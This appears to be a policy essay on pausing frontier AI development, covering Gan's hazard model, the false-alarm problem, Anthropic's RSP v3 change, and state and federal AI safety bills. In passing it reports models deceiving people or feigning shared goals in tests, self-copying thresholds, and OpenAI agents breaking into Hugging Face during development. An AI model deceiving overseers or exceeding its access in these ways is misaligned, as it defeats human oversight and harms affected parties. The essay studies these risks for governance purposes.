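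Gan distinguishes the danger of keeping the current model in use from the danger of creating a stronger one. Safety knowledge reduces both:

monthly hazard = (danger of the current model + danger of advancing) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause removes the danger of advancing for as long as it lasts. The current model remains dangerous, so the time is worth having only if safety research reduces later risks by more than the risk of waiting. For a short pause, the benefit per month is

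m × A − w.

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard during a pause. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 (equivalent to the 75% chance) and w is 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the remaining hazard by about 0.117. The benefit is smaller later, when the current model is more dangerous and less of the risk lies ahead. With the usual share of computing power going to safety, a pause that starts after 15.9 months adds to the total risk.

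What the company does during the pause makes a large difference:

| Policy in Gan's scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| 12 months' pause at the start, with the usual safety research and no growth in computing power | 40% |
| 12 months' pause at the start, with capability researchers' computing power moved to safety | 15% |
| 12 months of safety research only, then development with all spare computing power on safety | 2% |

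The 40% is an input from the AI Futures Project's estimate of what strict risk limits could achieve. Gan used it to work out how productive safety research would have to be. The other two results depend on that figure, so they aren't independent evidence that a one-year pause would work.

Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a delay of at most 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard in the scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 months. Development and the allowed delay together last 30 months, so no plan can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

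The company can keep both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. To do so, it spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows its original development path. Because available computing power has grown fourfold over one year and eightfold over 18 months, the company can repeat the early research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and put the rest into safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers receive no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have had over five years. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work between 57% and 69%.

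In this scenario, a pause has to lead to a lasting change in how the company works. If the company spends a year on safety and then returns to its usual 5% share for safety research, it exceeds the ceiling even at the assumed productivity.

Delay can also do harm if safety research achieves nothing. Gan estimates that, in that case, limiting the share of computing power for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with each dangerous model. But a one-year pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the company resumes with more computing power and passes through the later, riskier stages faster. The benefit of the pause could disappear if faster progress is more dangerous than Gan assumes.

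The model also simplifies by treating rivals as a fixed deadline and assuming that regulators can measure the hazard and enforce the rules. In its main results, safety knowledge from early models fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge fades by the end and research becomes three times as productive, the best time for a one-year pause moves from the start to about nine months in. Pausing then gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

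By the same formula, pausing capability research for two weeks at the start and moving its computing power to safety would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to about 72%. OpenAI's two-week pause had the narrower purpose of fixing known weaknesses in its research systems. A short pause can be enough for a task like that, but it is far too short for safety research whose results the company can't schedule.

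## What if the sign comes too early, or heeding it is costly?

A two-week pause to fix known weaknesses is fairly easy to defend, but years of expensive security work or a long halt are harder to justify for a danger that nobody can yet demonstrate. A lower alert threshold makes late safeguards less likely, but it also produces more false alarms and a longer wait for a harm that may never come. During that wait, people may stop responding to warnings, or the developer may drop the commitment.

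### False alarms and later compliance

Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence, because about three in four of them in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of warnings had been false alarms. They estimated that raising this share by one standard deviation increased expected deaths by 12 to 29%. The harm from false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer lead times, so they doubted that the National Weather Service could save lives by issuing warnings more readily.

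That study didn't observe whether people took shelter, and survey results differ from its findings. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person would act on a warning. Most people overestimated the warnings' accuracy, which may be why the false alarms had so little effect.

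Warnings may also work better if they state the probability of the danger. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing did, and it improved their decisions. An AI developer could likewise announce a 20% chance that its next model will cross a threshold, instead of only raising an alert.

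Even a modest loss of compliance can cancel the benefit of a lower threshold. Suppose one threshold gives warning of 60% of harms and people act on 90% of its alerts, so they respond to 54% of harms. If a lower threshold gives warning of 80% but people act on only 65% of its alerts, they respond to 52%. AI alerts are rarer than tornado warnings, and heeding one is far more disruptive than spending an hour in a basement, so a developer can't use the tornado studies to predict how quickly its own staff, or a government, would lose patience.

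### Commitments that have to last

The longer the wait for the harm, the more opportunities a developer has to abandon its commitment. Suppose safeguards take four months to build, lead times have the wide spread used earlier (σ = 0.8), and there is a constant monthly chance that the developer drops the commitment, which leaves no protection. The table gives the share of harms for which the safeguards are ready in time and still in place:

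| Median lead time | Never dropped | 1% chance a month | 3% chance a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 69% | 62% | 51% |
| 12 months | 92% | 77% | 58% |
| 24 months | 99% | 73% | 46% |

If a commitment is permanent, the earliest warning sign is best. But if there is even a 1% chance each month that the commitment will be abandoned, a sign that usually comes two years before the danger gives less protection than one that comes a year before. A very early threshold therefore needs either a safeguard that is easy to maintain or a law that makes the safeguard hard to drop.

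Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months, from September 2023 to February 2026. One revision in 29 months is about 3% a month, though a single revision is far too little evidence for estimating a rate.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to stop training or deploying a model if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 removed that promise. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but moved stronger ones into a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry. For automated AI research, for example, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, but doesn't guarantee that they will meet that standard.

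Anthropic added the regular Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors already pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Its main reason for the change was that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

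Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and his reasons have much to do with lead times. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to secure the weights against states by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. RAND's researchers thought the strongest security might take five years, so it could have arrived about three years after the models crossed the thresholds.

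He also argues that the old policy worked best when its goal was within reach. It helped get many departments to cooperate on making models harder to trick into helping with weapons, which he thinks would not have happened otherwise. But the next level of security felt "daunting and abstract", and staff could either gamble on long shots or make small improvements and hope they wouldn't need the rest soon. A company that must pause once it declares a threshold crossed also has a reason not to declare it.

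Karnofsky's other main argument concerns a "grey zone", in which a developer can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks other people would mostly see a pause by one developer alone during such a period as a false alarm.

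Negative slack can also support the opposite conclusion, because if the safeguards can't be ready in time, a halt is the only part of the commitment that still protects people from the company's own model. Whether that protection justifies a halt depends on how soon a competitor would create the same danger, and on whether the halt would persuade governments to restrain every developer.

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit its constraints than to maintain a promise it wouldn't honor. They still worry that if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report, it would attract much less attention than a pause, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Anthropic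 still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Williams and Freund argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. If Hashim is right, Anthropic was giving up a unilateral promise without supporting the kind of rule that its own argument calls for.

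In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, 2026, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February change. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signers by 24 November. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

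The timing helps the critics' case. On 10 November, eight and a half months after dropping the promise, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. The old policy had a similar threshold, which people inside the company generally understood to require security against states. The definition has changed since, but the promise would probably have taken effect that autumn. Companies have so far kept commitments that required weeks of delay or some extra filtering, as Anthropic did in 2025 and OpenAI did in 2026. But Anthropic dropped its promise, which could have stopped the company for years, before it was tested.

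### Clauses that depend on competitors

Even the early commitments had exceptions. When METR introduced the idea in 2023, it suggested that a developer might continue if competitors' progress was unacceptably dangerous and it had exhausted other ways to prevent the danger. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this approach overestimated how clearly tests would reveal the danger.

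Anthropic's first policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed weaker safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. As Williams and Freund point out, those policies began with strong safeguards that the company could relax. Version 3.0 begins with weaker ones and strengthens them in certain circumstances:

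| Circumstances | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will imminently have, a model that can automate research, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with a delay if necessary |
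| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

When Anthropic is ahead, the delay it promises lasts only as long as its lead. In 2025, the leading companies took precautions against biological weapons within 71 days of one another. If that gap reflects how far apart they really are, a developer that needs four months to finish its safeguards would have to resume before they were ready.

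The promise that applies when competitors are careful requires strong evidence about every one of them. If there are five competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of showing that it can contain the risk, the chance that all five will do so is only about 33%. And if every company makes only this promise, they could all keep it while using weak safeguards, because none has to adopt strong ones before the others do.

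In both cases, a lack of evidence lets development continue. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a clause applies, and finding out can take up much of the lead time. An outside body with access to every company could find this out sooner. Anthropic itself considers third-party oversight of all leading developers the best way to apply its recommendations.

### Waiting for proof or acting on past signs

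One view is that developers and governments should wait to act until somebody has demonstrated a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Early rules do sometimes turn out to be wrong. Anthropic originally planned stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own. In October 2024, it decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, should trigger only further tests and faster preparation.

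Waiting for proof makes sense if the safeguard is ready to switch on, or if the harm usually comes long after the ability. Otherwise the lead time can run out before the proof is found. Anthropic spent more than nine months in the grey zone without an answer. If lead times follow the distribution fitted to the six completed AI intervals, about 90% are shorter than nine months.

The opposite view is that developers should act as if they had written if-then commitments several years ago. In 2020, a cautious person might have promised to pause if an AI model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both in tests. Supporters of these "retroactive" commitments conclude that companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the necessary safeguards and developers put them in place. They think it matters little whether the behaviour fully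 met the old description, because commitments should cover potential danger as well as proven danger.

This approach makes it harder for a developer to redefine a threshold each time a model reaches it. But most of these commitments are hypothetical, so people today can choose them already knowing which signs have appeared. The self-copying threshold also shows that a real commitment from 2023 could set its threshold too low. And a pause that lasts until researchers agree may never end.

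The absence of a catastrophe since those signs appeared is weaker evidence against them than it may seem. Suppose a sign appeared two years ago, and there was then an even chance that it was genuine. Using the wide spread again, the table shows how two years without the harm should change that estimate:

| Median lead time if the sign is genuine | Chance that it is genuine after two quiet years |
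|---|---|
| 1 year | 16% |
| 2 years | 33% |
| 5 years | 47% |

If genuine signs usually come five years ahead, two uneventful years are little evidence that a sign was false. Whether a one-in-three chance justifies a halt depends on how much harm would come from acting too early or too late, but it can justify less drastic steps such as closer monitoring. Developers could also use part of the retroactive argument without accepting all of it. For example, a company that raises a threshold could keep reporting whether its models would have crossed the old one.

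### What California's law requires

A law can make every developer bear the cost of safeguards at once, which a company's own promise can't. But California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. FPF's *California’s SB 53* explains that advanced AI developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and that the law also covers incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* gives the law's thresholds as 10²⁶ computing operations and $500 million in revenue. These thresholds determine which companies the law covers, not when a model is dangerous.

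Each company still chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. The law requires incidents to be reported within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it sets no deadline for having safeguards ready. Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) notes that California sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have also passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

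*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, describes SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use for later rules. The report calls the law a critical first step and says California will need better ways to evaluate models and respond to self-improving AI. Incident reports would be especially useful for estimating lead times if they included the date when the developer could first have noticed the problem.

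The "verify" part is still weak. SB 53 legally holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check compliance, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). ARI, a campaign group, expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Making commitments legally binding also gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 could not have made Anthropic keep its pause commitment after the company removed it, and Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate document.

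*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for stronger rules that California published on 18 November 2026. Under these, the state would set minimum standards, require independent checks during training as well as deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Legislators would still have to pass these measures, and Moses notes that new California laws usually take effect the following January.

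### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would give the government power to block dangerous models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, but Congress has not passed any of them.

| Law or proposal | Who decides what is too dangerous | When safeguards must be ready |
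|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Each company, in its own framework | No date in the law |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A regulator could block a model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | No general deadline |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator, through a licence | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The government, through safety standards | Before internal or external deployment |

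Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, which was meant to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones on audits, incident reports and risk assessment. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. It would still leave developers without a federal standard to build towards. ARI (2026) and other groups had called such a standard the minimum in a September letter to the Senate.

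Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would make release the deadline for safeguards. If they are late, the model would be held back, as would competitors' models. This is close to the original if-then commitment, except that a regulator would enforce it instead of the company. But licensing release would not address harm during development, which is when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

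The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. The bill might still not cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face if a test run doesn't count as internal use. The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also plan civil penalties and emergency powers, according to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

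This bill is also the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of progress. The government could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would lengthen the lead time. A limit that restored the older doubling time of 7 months would roughly double the time between the alert threshold and the capability threshold, though officials would need a reliable way to measure growth.

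Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. Until then, the bill's main protection would be the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order, which would be available almost immediately. That power depends on somebody noticing the danger and telling the government before the harm occurs.
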